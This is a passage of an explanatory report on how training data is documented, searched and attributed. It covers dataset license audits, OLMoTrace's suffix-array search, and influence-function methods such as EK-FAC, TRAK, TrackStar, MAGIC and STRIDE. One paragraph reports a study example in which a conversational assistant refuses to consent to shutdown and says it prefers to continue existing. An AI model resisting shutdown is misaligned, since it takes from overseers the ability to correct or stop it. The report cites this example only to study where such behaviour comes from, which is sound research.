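The same audit reports that the license category was too permissive for 29 percent of the datasets on GitHub, 27 percent on Hugging Face and 16 percent on Papers with Code. These figures include restricted datasets with no label at all, which make up 374 of the 544 cases on GitHub, so missing labels were a larger problem there than wrong ones. Where a label was wrong, it was usually, it seems, because somebody assumed that the license for a project's code also covered its data.

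More recent work suggests that the problem persists, although the samples are too different to compare rates. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,015 datasets labeled with permissive licenses, which allow almost any use as long as the license text and copyright notice stay attached. Only 3.5 percent of the datasets included the license text, and 2.3 percent included both the text and the notice. The notice matters more for tracing because it names the rights holder. Of the models trained on datasets that had both, only about 28 percent kept the notice.

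Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, followed 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application and found that 62.3 percent included at least one item with no declared license. A popular dataset appears in thousands of chains, so a few datasets account for most of the chains with a missing license. In 89.5 percent of cases where a model with a definite license was trained on a dataset without one, the dataset was among the most frequent tenth of such datasets. Documenting those few datasets properly would therefore fill many of the gaps. But the study could include only the 7.1 percent of models on Hugging Face that list their training datasets there. Outsiders can't trace the other models to the datasets they were trained on.

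Books3 is the best-known case of a false license label. It contains 196,640 books from a pirate library but circulated under the permissive MIT license. Jewitt and colleagues connect it to *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which a federal court accepted the training itself as fair use but didn't excuse Anthropic for obtaining and storing pirated copies. The outcome therefore depended on where the copies came from, which the Books3 label had obscured. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

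Synthetic text, which another model wrote, has no author or web address to recover. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) audited 3,916 public datasets, 3,717 of them text for post-training. Synthetic text grew from less than 0.1 percent of the volume of text from online encyclopedias in 2020 to 10 percent by 2024. The most common generator, with 15 percent of the synthetic datasets, was "ChatGPT, version unspecified". OpenAI has used the name ChatGPT for many different models, so an investigator can't repeat the generation. Even if the exact version were known, OpenAI hasn't published that model's training data.

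The audit also found that 79 percent of the text tokens were in datasets that had a permissive license or no license but included at least one source that restricted commercial use. Often that source was a model whose owner forbids using its output to build competitors. The audit counted all of a dataset's tokens even if only one source had the restriction, so the figure probably overstates how much text is affected.

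Developers can avoid part of this problem by recording how each synthetic item is made when they generate it. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026), a study of synthetic medical speech, recommends keeping a hash of each item, the source material that seeded it, the generator, the prompt and settings, and whether the item passed the filters. It advises against assigning each item a single source, since one item may derive from several seeds and one seed may produce many items. The study covers one pipeline with about an hour and a half of speech. The same records would work for text, but nobody can reconstruct them for the billions of synthetic tokens already in circulation.

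Another option is to leave out text with an unclear history. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of public domain and openly licensed text, used the Data Provenance Initiative's annotations to select task datasets that have open licenses, draw on recognized public domain sources and contain no text written by models.

### How OLMoTrace searches 4.6 trillion tokens

Search lets an investigator start with a sentence the model wrote and look for it in the training data. Documentation matters less for this, as long as somebody has kept the text. Ai2's OLMoTrace finds phrases in the model's answer that appear word for word in the training data, highlights them, and lists documents that contain them.

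A program that read the corpus from start to finish for every question would be far too slow. OLMoTrace instead uses an index called a suffix array. As *Koala* (2023), an earlier search tool, defines it, this is a sorted list of all the suffixes of a text, where a suffix is everything from some position to the end. Take a corpus of five words, "the cat saw the dog". Its suffixes in alphabetical order are:

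1. cat saw the dog
2. dog
3. saw the dog
4. the cat saw the dog
5. the dog

Both occurrences of "the" are now next to each other, as in a dictionary. To find a phrase, the program checks whether it comes before or after the middle of the list, then repeats this with the half that could contain it. For 4.6 trillion positions, this takes about 42 steps.

The list stores only the position at which each suffix starts. *Infini-gram* (2024), which describes the search engine behind OLMoTrace, reports that this takes 7 bytes of storage per token: 2 for the token and 5 for the position. That comes to about 32 terabytes for the OLMo data, which fits on ordinary solid-state disks.

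OLMoTrace then looks for the longest matches. Say the model has written "saw the cat". The program looks up the whole phrase, which isn't in the corpus. In the list, the phrase would come directly before "saw the dog", and the longest match must be with one of the two entries next to that place. In this case the match is "saw the". The program does the same from the second word, which gives "the cat", and from the third, which gives "cat". It drops "cat" because "the cat" already contains it. Since each starting position needs only one lookup, the program can run all the lookups for an answer in parallel. A match can't continue past the end of a sentence, so a copied paragraph shows up as several matches.

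Most of the matches are stock phrases such as "it is one of the". To filter them out, the program multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each match:

P(match) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(last token),

where p is the token's share of the whole training corpus. It keeps the matches with the lowest P, one for every 20 tokens in the answer. Suppose five common words each make up 1 percent of the corpus. Together they score 10⁻¹⁰. Two rare words that each occur once in a million score 10⁻¹², so the two-word phrase ranks ahead of the five-word one. When Liu and colleagues ranked matches by length instead, the documents they retrieved were less relevant.

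For each remaining match, the program retrieves up to ten passages, chosen at random if there are more. It merges overlapping matches and then ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents higher when they share words with a query, especially rare words. The query is the user's question plus the model's answer. Brighter colors mark the more relevant documents.

The merging can mislead users. If "saw the" and "the cat" both survive the filter, OLMoTrace highlights "saw the cat" as one block, even if no document in the corpus contains those three words in a row. Verifying that a model copied a long passage therefore requires opening the documents and checking how much of the passage each one contains.

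Liu and colleagues timed the search on 98 conversations between people at Ai2 and the models. The answers averaged 458 tokens, and the search took 4.46 seconds on average on a machine with 64 virtual processors and no graphics chips. An index for a corpus five times as large would take up about 160 terabytes, and storing it would cost little compared with training on the corpus. The obstacle to searching a closed frontier model's training text this way is that only the developer has access to it.

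The relevance ratings are more modest. An expert scored the top five documents for each conversation from 0 to 3. For a question about breast cancer symptoms, a page on heart attacks would get 0, one on cancer in general 1, one on the side effects of breast cancer treatment 2, and one on a breast cancer symptom 3. The first document averaged 1.90 and the top five 1.43. Liu and colleagues then switched to ratings by GPT-4o, which mostly agreed with the expert's (a rank correlation of 0.73), and used them to tune the system. By these ratings, the final version averaged 1.82 for the first document and 1.50 for the top five, and 63 percent of the first documents got a 2 or 3.

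In more than a third of the conversations, the top-ranked document was off topic or too general. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the system was tuned to score well with the same model that graded it, and no human rated the final version. The system is still good enough to help people explore.

### What a match shows

In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an OLMo model writes "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair," and OLMoTrace highlights the words. The user clicks on them and gets ten documents, the tool's maximum for one match. The user opens one, reads the surrounding text, and finds the web address it came from. The user has some reason to believe the claim if the page belongs to a museum in Seattle, but should look further if it belongs to a content farm.

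The match is strong evidence about provenance because it shows that these words, in this order, were in the training data, and it identifies at least one source for them. A novelist who finds a distinctive sentence of hers in the corpus, for example, can show that it was there without using statistics.

Finding a page in the training data that contains the same words as a model's answer doesn't establish that the page caused the answer. Liu and colleagues say users shouldn't read the documents as having a causal effect on the output, or as evidence for it. At least nine other documents contain the same words, and probably many more state the fact in other words, so deleting that one page would likely have almost no effect on the answer, and deleting all ten might have none.

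In another example, an OLMo model solves a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, and OLMoTrace finds one line of the solution in the post-training data: the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. The model may have memorized that line. But there are only a few usual ways to write this calculation, so a model that had learned to do it would write the same line and produce the same match.

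The absence of a highlight is even weaker evidence. OLMoTrace displays only the most distinctive matches, so a plain sentence without a highlight may still be in the corpus word for word. Changing a single word or comma also prevents an exact match.

*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second problem with a search that also accepts similar words and small insertions or deletions. A search for "olympics gold medalist" also finds "olympic gold medallist". The method represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways, and discards a candidate phrase once it finds that the phrase's opening words don't occur in the corpus. On 1.4 trillion tokens, 95 percent of searches finished within 0.28 seconds. The index takes up 21.6 terabytes, about three times the size of the text.

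They used it to look for test questions that had leaked into the corpus. Exact search flagged 338 of 2,564 questions, and the looser search added 36. The researchers read all 36 and judged 29 to be real leaks. One test question gives the sum of two numbers as 25 and their difference as 11, and asks for the larger number. The corpus has the same question with a sum of 139 and a difference of 19, followed by its solution.

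The fairly small increase of 29 over 338 doesn't show that exact search finds nearly everything, because the comparison covers only the kinds of rewording that SoftMatcha 2 can detect. Yoneda and colleagues acknowledge that it compares single words and can't match "U.S." with "United States". If a student had rewritten a whole explanation in her own words, or somebody had translated it from Russian, both searches would probably miss it, even though the model could still have learned from it.

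## How do attribution methods estimate which training examples shaped an output?

The direct way to learn whether a document mattered is to retrain the model without it, but doing this for every document would take too long and cost too much. Training a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set with 50,000 training photographs, takes three to five minutes on one A100 chip, judging by the timings in *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025). Retraining it without each photograph in turn would take three to six months on that chip. Retraining Olmo 3 once would cost about $2.75 million, so testing 1,000 documents one by one would cost about $2.75 billion.

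Random variation between training runs further increases the compute needed. If σ is the standard deviation of results across runs on identical data, the averages of n runs with a document and n runs without it will typically differ by about σ√(2/n) through chance alone. If the document's true effect is a hundredth of σ, reducing this chance difference to half the size of the effect would take about 80,000 runs with the document and 80,000 without it.

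### The influence function

Most attribution methods derive from the influence function, which the statistician Frank Hampel described in 1974. Koh and Liang brought it into deep learning with *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

Training searches for parameters that make the total loss small, where the loss on an example measures how badly the model does on it. An example's gradient lists how fast its loss rises as each parameter increases. Each example therefore pulls the parameters in the direction opposite its gradient, which lowers its loss. At the minimum of the total loss, these pulls cancel, so the gradients of all the examples add up to zero.

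Now remove example i, whose gradient is gᵢ. The other pulls no longer cancel and push the parameters in the direction of gᵢ. The parameters move until the remaining examples push back equally hard. How far that is depends on the curvature of the loss, since a steep-sided valley allows only a short move and a shallow one a long move. The Hessian, H, is the table of these curvatures, with one entry for every pair of parameters. With a single parameter, one divides the push by the curvature. With many parameters, one multiplies by the inverse of the table:

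change in parameters ≈ H⁻¹gᵢ.

An investigator cares about an output, such as the probability of a certain answer. Let q be the gradient of that output, which lists how fast it rises with each parameter. Then

change in output ≈ q · H⁻¹gᵢ,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The formula needs no retraining. It estimates what happens when the example goes away, so the counterfactual effect of having the example is the same number with the opposite sign. Papers use both signs. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), for instance, a positive score means that removing the example would lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

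### A line through three points

The whole calculation fits on paper for a model with one parameter. Take the model y = θx and fit it by least squares to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 4). The best value is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x²:

θ = (1 + 4 + 4) / (1 + 4 + 1) = 9/6 = 1.5.

If the loss on a point is ½(θx − y)², its gradient is x(θx − y) and its curvature is x². The total curvature is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. For the point (1, 4), the gradient is 1 × (1.5 − 4) = −2.5, so the influence function predicts that removing the point will change θ by −2.5/6 = −0.417. Refitting the line to the other two points gives θ = 1, a change of −0.5.

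| Point removed | Gradient | Estimated change in θ | Actual change in θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | +0.083 | +0.1 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | +0.333 | +1.0 |
| (1, 4) | −2.5 | −0.417 | −0.5 |

Suppose the query is the model's prediction at x = 10, which is 15. The prediction rises by 10 for each unit increase in θ, so the estimated change from removing (1, 4) is 10 × −0.417 = −4.17. The actual change is −5.

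All three estimates have the right sign but are too small in magnitude, and the one for (2, 2) is only a third of the true value. The formula's numerator is correct, but it divides by the curvature of all three points instead of the two that remain. Removing (1, 4) takes away 1 of the 6 units of curvature, so the correct change is −2.5/5 = −0.5. Removing (2, 2) takes away 4 of the 6, so the correct change is 2/2 = +1.0.

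With millions of examples, a single one usually contributes very little curvature, so this error nearly vanishes. It returns when an investigator removes a large group, such as every example from one supplier. Individual effects also don't simply add up to the effect of removing a group. Removing both (2, 2) and (1, 4) leaves only (1, 1) and lowers θ by 0.5, but adding their true individual effects, +1.0 and −0.5, would predict a rise of 0.5. So an investigator couldn't determine the effect of a whole batch even from perfect scores for every example.

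Neural networks add problems that don't arise when fitting a straight line. Their loss has many valleys, which are almost flat in some directions, and developers usually stop training before the model reaches the bottom of one. Retraining without an example could also take the model into a different valley, and a calculation made at the bottom of the original valley can't predict that.

### Grading the estimates

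To check a method, researchers retrain some models after all, though far fewer than a full comparison would need. The usual grade is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. The experimenter draws random subsets of the training data, trains a model without each subset, and records how the output for a query changed. The method predicts each change by adding up its scores for the missing examples. In the notation of Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, the score for query q is

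LDS = ρ(Δ̂(S), Δ(S)),

where S is the subset left out, Δ̂ is the predicted change, Δ is the actual change, and ρ is the rank correlation over the subsets. A score of 1 means that the method put the retrained models in exactly the right order, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. Researchers then average over many queries.

The table above gives a small example of removing one point at a time, with θ as the output. The estimates rank the removals as (1, 4), (1, 1), (2, 2), from the largest fall in θ to the largest rise. The actual changes have the same order, so the LDS is 1, even though one estimate was off by a factor of three. Removing two points at a time gives estimates of −0.333, −0.083 and +0.417, while the actual changes are −0.5, −0.5 and +2.5. The LDS drops to 0.87 because the estimates differ for two removals that have the same effect.

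The LDS thus measures only whether a method's predictions are in the right order, not whether they are the right size. It also tests sums of attribution scores over random subsets of training examples, so a method can score well and still be wrong about the one document an investigator suspects of shaping an output.

### Shrinking the Hessian

The influence function is hard to use on a language model mainly because the Hessian, H, is so large. For a model with 52 billion parameters, H has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Older methods approximated H⁻¹gᵢ iteratively without storing H, but this could take thousands of steps, each requiring about as much computation as a gradient.

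In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) made the calculation practical at that size with an approximation called EK-FAC. The largest model previously analyzed with influence functions had 300 million parameters. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and replaces its curvature table with a combination of two much smaller ones. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full table would have a trillion entries. The two smaller tables have a million entries each and are easy to invert. The estimates were about as accurate as those of older methods and took far less time to compute.

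In the best-known example from Grosse and colleagues, a conversational assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages merely shared words with the reply. One was about Anglican churches in the American colonies that had grown used to "existing under their own authority". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and another was about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. The researchers took this as a sign that larger models generalize from the meaning of a text more than from its wording.

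That reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The reply came from a post-trained assistant, while the influence scores were for pretrained models. The team could search only a fraction of the pretraining corpus, so it probably missed more influential passages. Nobody retrained the model without the text about Hal, and Grosse and colleagues warn that influence functions for neural networks match actual retraining poorly. They interpret the scores more narrowly, as estimates of how the model would respond to a change in the data if it had to stay close to its current parameters.

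### Compressing the gradients

Computing a gradient for every passage in a corpus takes a lot of compute, and repeating this for each new question would take even more. Saving the gradients would avoid the repetition, but each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. For 365 million passages and a model with 8 billion parameters, this would mean storing nearly 3 × 10¹⁸ numbers.

*TRAK* (2023) uses a random projection to compress each gradient to k numbers. Each number is a weighted sum of all the gradient's entries, with random weights that are drawn once and reused for every gradient. Because the weights are shared, gradients that pointed in similar directions still do after compression. The dot product of two compressed gradients equals that of the originals on average. For two nearly unrelated gradients of length 1, the typical error is about 1/√k, which is 0.1 for k =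 100 and 0.004 for k = 65,536.

Even an error of 0.1 is enough to hide the influential passages, because among hundreds of millions of unrelated ones, some will score several times that by chance. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) likewise concludes from theory that too few projections can keep TRAK from identifying influential points reliably. It also concludes that treating the network as approximately linear introduces substantial error but still lets TRAK separate highly influential examples from unimportant ones. The formal results hold for models with fewer parameters than training examples.

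Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, took the approach to a full pretraining corpus with a method called TrackStar. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, the web corpus described earlier, which came to 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. For each passage, TrackStar

1. computes the gradient and divides each entry by the size that is typical for that parameter, a crude correction for curvature;
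2. compresses the result to 65,536 numbers by random projection;
3. applies a second curvature correction, which also plays down whatever the queries have in common, such as the phrase "is located in the following country";
4. scales the result to length 1 and saves it.

A query goes through the same steps, and each passage's score is the dot product of its saved gradient with the query's. The second correction applies one half of the inverse Hessian to the passage and the other half to the query, so each passage needs processing only once. The saved gradients took up 87 terabytes. The scores for the 8-billion-parameter model were still improving when each saved gradient had 65,536 numbers, but the team didn't have the memory for more.

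Without the scaling in the last step, the method found almost nothing useful, because long, irrelevant passages tend to have large gradients and ranked first for many queries. Such problems had not shown up in small tests. When Chang and colleagues reproduced TRAK on a task with 300 wrong candidates per question, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401. This measure gives 1 if the first result is correct, 1/2 if the first correct result is second, and so on. When TRAK had to search 19.6 million sentences, its score was 0.001. Chang and colleagues attribute this poor result mainly to the lack of scaling and to TRAK's choice of which output to differentiate.

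### Passages that state a fact often influence the model less

Chang and colleagues used 5,415 simple facts, such as the country that Carleton College is in. For each fact, they retrieved ten passages from C4 with each of three methods: TrackStar, BM25 (the search formula that OLMoTrace uses for ranking), and Gecko, a model that compares the meanings of texts. BM25 and Gecko do not use the language model being studied.

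The researchers used another language model to judge whether each passage states the fact. To test whether the passage influences the 8-billion-parameter model, they trained the finished model for a single step on that passage alone and measured how much more probable the right answer became.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
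| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Ordinary search (BM25) was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but TrackStar's passages affected the model more than twice as much. Poor retrieval by BM25 doesn't fully explain this gap. In a second experiment with Wikipedia sentences, even sentences known to state the fact raised its probability by only 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar retrieved.

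Some of the influential passages make sense. The top passage for the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema said that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. The top passage for Alemayehu Shumye's place of death was about a different man with the same first name, and that name may have been enough for the model to guess Addis Ababa. In 62 percent of cases, the passage contained at least part of the answer, so it may simply have made the model more likely to produce those words. Other results look like noise, such as the advertisement for a comics podcast that was the top passage for the city where Cadillac began.

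Wrong answers are more interesting to an investigator. When asked what language the word "Présent" belongs to, the model answered English, and one of the top passages was a web page repeating that an entry was "only available in English". A search for pages about the French word wouldn't have suggested this connection. But of the 1,592 wrong answers in the sample, 28.5 percent had a passage that supported them, often because the answer was right in another sense. For instance, the model placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom, which does have a Victoria Park, but the answer key listed Australia.

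The test somewhat favors TrackStar, because a small training step on a passage changes the query's loss roughly in proportion to the dot product of their gradients, and TrackStar's score is a corrected version of that product. Training on a passage at the end also differs from leaving it out from the start. A passage that taught the model a fact early on may have almost no gradient left, because the model now predicts it well. Chang and colleagues suggest this as one reason why fact-stating passages became rarer among the top results for the most common facts. TrackStar may therefore be better at finding passages that could still change the model's output than passages that originally shaped it.

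The gap also narrowed as models grew. TrackStar returned more passages that stated the fact for the 8-billion-parameter model than for smaller ones, and more late in training than early in training. Whether that trend continues in much larger models is unknown.

### Following the training run backward

Methods based on the final model don't account for how training reached it, whereas Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC follows the training run that produced it. Each training step adds up the gradients of a small batch of examples and uses the sum to update the parameters. MAGIC gives every example a weight w, normally 1, and multiplies the example's gradient by it. The finished model's loss on a query is then a function of all the weights, and setting an example's weight to 0 removes it from training.

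MAGIC computes how fast the loss on a query changes with each training example's weight. It starts with the gradient of that loss at the final parameters and works back through the training run. At each step, it reloads the saved state and the batch, calculates how much a small change in each example's weight would have affected the loss through that step's update, and carries the gradient back to the previous step. Adding up these effects over all steps gives each example's exact influence on the query.

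MAGIC computes the slope exactly, which removes the error from approximating the Hessian and from assuming that training reached a minimum of the loss. It still predicts the effect of removing an example by extending a straight line from weight 1 down to weight 0. This can fail for the same reason as in the example with three points, where the slopes were also exact but the estimate for (2, 2) was a third of the true value.

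MAGIC predicts how a specific model would have turned out with different training data, while most earlier methods predict how a new model would turn out on average. Ilyas and Engstrom make this possible by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that retraining on the same data always gives the same model. People investigating a particular incident usually want a prediction about the specific model involved.

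With a random 1 percent of the data removed, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 on the CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, it reached 0.97 for fine-tuning data, while the alternatives did no better than guessing. The scores fell as the removed share grew toward 20 percent, as expected from a straight-line estimate.

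MAGIC needs one backward pass through the whole training run for every query, which takes three to five times as much compute as the training itself. For one CIFAR-10 photograph, this took 15 minutes, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But TRAK and EK-FAC can reuse most of their work for the next query, and MAGIC can't. At Olmo 3's estimated training cost, a single query would cost between $8 million and $14 million, if MAGIC worked on a run that long.

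Chen and colleagues reduce the computation needed per query. One backward pass can start from any weighted mixture of query gradients, and it returns the same mixture of the queries' influence scores. If many queries depend on the training data in similar ways, a few well-chosen mixtures contain most of the information. The paper introduces two algorithms for choosing them: MAGE, which is designed to recover the scores themselves, and SPELL, which is designed to get the best LDS. Each beat the existing alternatives at its own task on a small image classifier and on a language model with 92 million parameters. Every pass still has to go through the whole training run, so the method reduces the number of passes needed for many queries but doesn't make each pass shorter.

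### Long runs break the calculation

Ilyas and Engstrom started with a pretrained Gemma-2B and attributed its behavior only to the fine-tuning examples. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied MAGIC to language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters, trained from scratch on equal parts web text and synthetic arithmetic. They tested the models on 200 problems that required adding and then multiplying, an order that never appeared in the training data.

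The calculation overflowed on the 86-million-parameter model. The sensitivity that MAGIC passes back grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent per step. Steady growth of 0.4 percent multiplies a number by about 10⁵³ over the run's 30,518 steps, but the 32-bit numbers common in machine learning cannot exceed about 10³⁸. Almost 45 percent of the scores were infinite or undefined. Capping the growth gave finite scores, but the LDS was only 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs. With 12 retrained models per run, these values could easily have been due to chance.

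Attribution worked much better over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints of the larger model, from before it could solve any of the problems to when it solved most of them, and attributed only the 100 steps after each one. The LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99. On the smaller model, one 400-step window had an LDS of −0.08, but it also used smaller batches, so its length may not be the only reason for the low score.

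A developer with saved checkpoints could use this to examine the training steps during which a behavior appeared. The developer would learn which data mattered during those steps, given what the model had already learned. The calculation would not include earlier training, which may have made the behavior possible.

Lee and colleagues also compared rankings of the same blocks of 512 tokens across runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimizers. The rankings were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.09), so which particular blocks helped depended largely on the run. But the same kinds of data, worked examples and simple arithmetic facts, consistently appeared among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. When the team removed all the worked examples and continued training, the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 148 after removing the same amount of data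 at random. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so the model may have needed them as much for the format as for the arithmetic.

Investigators may therefore be able to identify the kind of data that caused a behavior with more confidence than they can identify the specific document. A deployed model came from one particular training run, so there is still an answer to which document caused its behavior, but deleting the same document won't necessarily fix another developer's model.

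### Finding examples through groups

Another way to estimate influence is to remove groups of training examples and measure how the output's score changes, without tracing gradients back to each example. This is similar to pooled blood testing, where a laboratory mixes samples from many people and identifies who is infected from a few tests. Suppose seven documents may have influenced an answer. Group A contains documents 4, 5, 6 and 7, group B contains 2, 3, 6 and 7, and group C contains 1, 3, 5 and 7. Removing A or C lowers the answer's score by 0.2, and removing B has no effect. Document 5 can explain both drops by itself, because it is the only document in A and C but not in B.

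The three measurements are also consistent with documents 1 and 4 each contributing 0.2. To choose between the two explanations, the method has to assume that few documents matter, which favors document 5. That choice may be wrong if the assumption is false.

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse et al., 2026) applies this to language models. The largest experiment divided about 11.4 million training examples among 1,000 overlapping groups, with each example in ten of them. To avoid retraining the model 1,000 times, STRIDE leaves it unchanged and learns a small add-on for each group. The add-on shifts the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, to imitate the effect of that group's data. For a query, the program applies each add-on in turn and records how the loss changes. This gives 1,000 measurements for about 11.4 million unknown scores, one per example. A standard technique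 called the Lasso then finds scores that fit the measurements while keeping the sum of their sizes small, which sets nearly all of them to zero.

The training procedure uses no retrained models, although Dagli and colleagues describe the add-ons as fitted to the responses of such models. It rewards an add-on for improving predictions on its own group and penalizes it for changing predictions elsewhere. This is closer to estimating the effect of extra training on a group than the effect of leaving that group out.

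STRIDE was tested on pretraining runs of four models, from 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, with 500 queries each. STRIDE's average LDS was between 0.158 and 0.179, the best of the methods compared. For the largest model, the calculation took 9.9 hours on one H100 chip. The paper's claim that STRIDE is more than 12 times faster than its strongest rival relies partly on extrapolation, because that rival was too slow to finish on the largest model.

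An LDS of 0.17 is low. For the largest model, STRIDE also had a Kendall's τ of 0.128, which is the share of pairs it put in the right order minus the share it put in the wrong order. Given two retrained models, STRIDE would therefore correctly pick the one with the larger change about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. GTE, a general text-similarity model that uses no information about the language model under study, reached an LDS of 0.128 in three hours, compared with STRIDE's 0.167.

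These figures aren't directly comparable to MAGIC's 0.96. STRIDE's benchmark covered pretraining and used models trained on only about 30 percent of the data, a much larger change than removing 1 percent. On fine-tuning data, STRIDE's LDS ranged from 0.16 to 0.40, and it scored lower than an earlier method on two of four datasets. The 0.40 comes from a dataset with only five subsets, too few for a reliable rank correlation.

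STRIDE also depends on influence being concentrated in a few examples. For a typical query on the largest model, it identified 56 influential examples out of 11.4 million. But the Lasso tends to produce short lists, so this is weak evidence that only a few examples mattered. Grosse and colleagues found that a few sequences had far more influence than most, but that total influence was spread over many. If that is generally true, STRIDE's 56 examples may represent thousands of others.

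Two further tests in the paper are inconclusive. In one, Dagli and colleagues trained the model for one step on STRIDE's top examples and compared the result with a step on random examples, much as Chang and colleagues had done. The differences were close to zero. Dagli and colleagues treat negative values as a success, but under their formula a negative value means the top examples raised the answer's probability less than random examples did.

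In the other test, they planted copies of mathematics problems in the fine-tuning data of a small model and checked whether each method could find the copy behind a given answer. STRIDE found 33 percent of the copies, and a gradient method called LoGRA found 62 percent. A copy counted as found if its score was among the 100 highest or the 100 lowest. Counting the lowest scores makes sense for LoGRA, which can give an example a strongly negative score. But STRIDE's lowest scores are zeros, so its 33 percent includes some copies to which it assigned no influence.

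## How reliable are attribution estimates for large language models?

Two attribution methods applied to the same answer may produce very different lists of influential documents. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. They fine-tuned seven open models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets covering general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and fact tracing. They scored 1,000 random training documents for each combination of model and dataset.

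The methods fall into four families according to the information they use. Four methods compare gradients, including the influence function with its curvature correction. Three use the model's internal activity, such as its last-layer activations. Two use separate embedding models, which turn a text into numbers that represent its meaning. The last three, including BM25, compare words.

Schoenegger and Roth call the rank correlation between gradient methods and embedding methods "negligible". They also tried an easier test, in which a program uses one method's scores for two documents to predict which document another method ranks higher. Guessing gets 50 percent right. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only for pairs of methods from the same family, and the only pairs from different families to exceed 65 percent combined a word-overlap method with an embedding method. The pattern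 was much the same for every model and dataset. When they clustered the methods separately for each combination of model and dataset, the clusterings correlated at 0.71 to 0.80 on average. Those correlations measure how stable the pattern is, not how well the methods agree with each other.

Agreement was poor even among some of the gradient methods. The influence function's scores had almost no rank correlation with those of simpler gradient comparisons, although these pairs of methods did fairly well on the pairwise test. For one such pair, the test was right about 56 percent of the time on general instructions and roughly 67 to 76 percent on the other datasets. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that the curvature correction changes the scores but keeps the information about which document matters more. Another possible explanation is that the test fits a new regression for every query, which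 can reverse the sign of the scores, so two methods that rank documents in exactly opposite orders would pass perfectly. Good pairwise results with an average correlation near zero suggest that the methods agree on some queries and contradict each other on others.

This study doesn't establish which method is right, because nobody retrained a model without the documents. Most of 1,000 random documents probably have very little influence on a given answer, so a full ranking of them may be mostly noise. But the gradient methods' rankings didn't agree strongly even on a measure that gives more weight to the top of the lists.

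The methods disagree partly because they measure similarity differently. BM25 often picked examples that shared boilerplate from a prompt template. Gradient and embedding methods were more likely to group examples by the kind of response, and sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements about a model's knowledge cutoff. Either approach could be useful, depending on whether the investigator wants to trace a phrase or a behavior. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports their preferred claim. A reviewer could guard against this by requiring the developer to name its method before running it.

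### Do the scores predict the effect of removing data?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence functions on several tasks in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* and found consistently poor performance in most settings. They give three reasons. Approximating the inverse Hessian introduces unavoidable errors at the scale of these models, and fine-tuning may stop before the model has converged. They consider the third reason more fundamental: changes in a model's parameters don't necessarily correspond to changes in its behavior.

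Better mathematics could reduce the first two problems, but the third would remain even with a perfect Hessian. Suppose a document slightly raises the probability that a model will refuse a request. The investigator won't see any difference if the model was already almost certain to refuse, but the same small change could turn an answer into a refusal if the case was borderline.

Methods that follow the training run step by step don't assume that training reached a minimum. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found another error in many of these methods. The formulas in these methods assume stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each update is the gradient multiplied by the learning rate. Developers usually train modern models with AdamW, which uses running averages of past gradients to scale the update for each parameter. A document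 therefore continues to affect later updates through those averages, and the SGD formulas omit this effect.

Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW and compared both versions' predictions with the results of retraining. For each test, they removed one example from one update, repeated the rest of the run, and measured the change in the model's loss. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes.

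| Model and training | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, continued pretraining | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, continued pretraining | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

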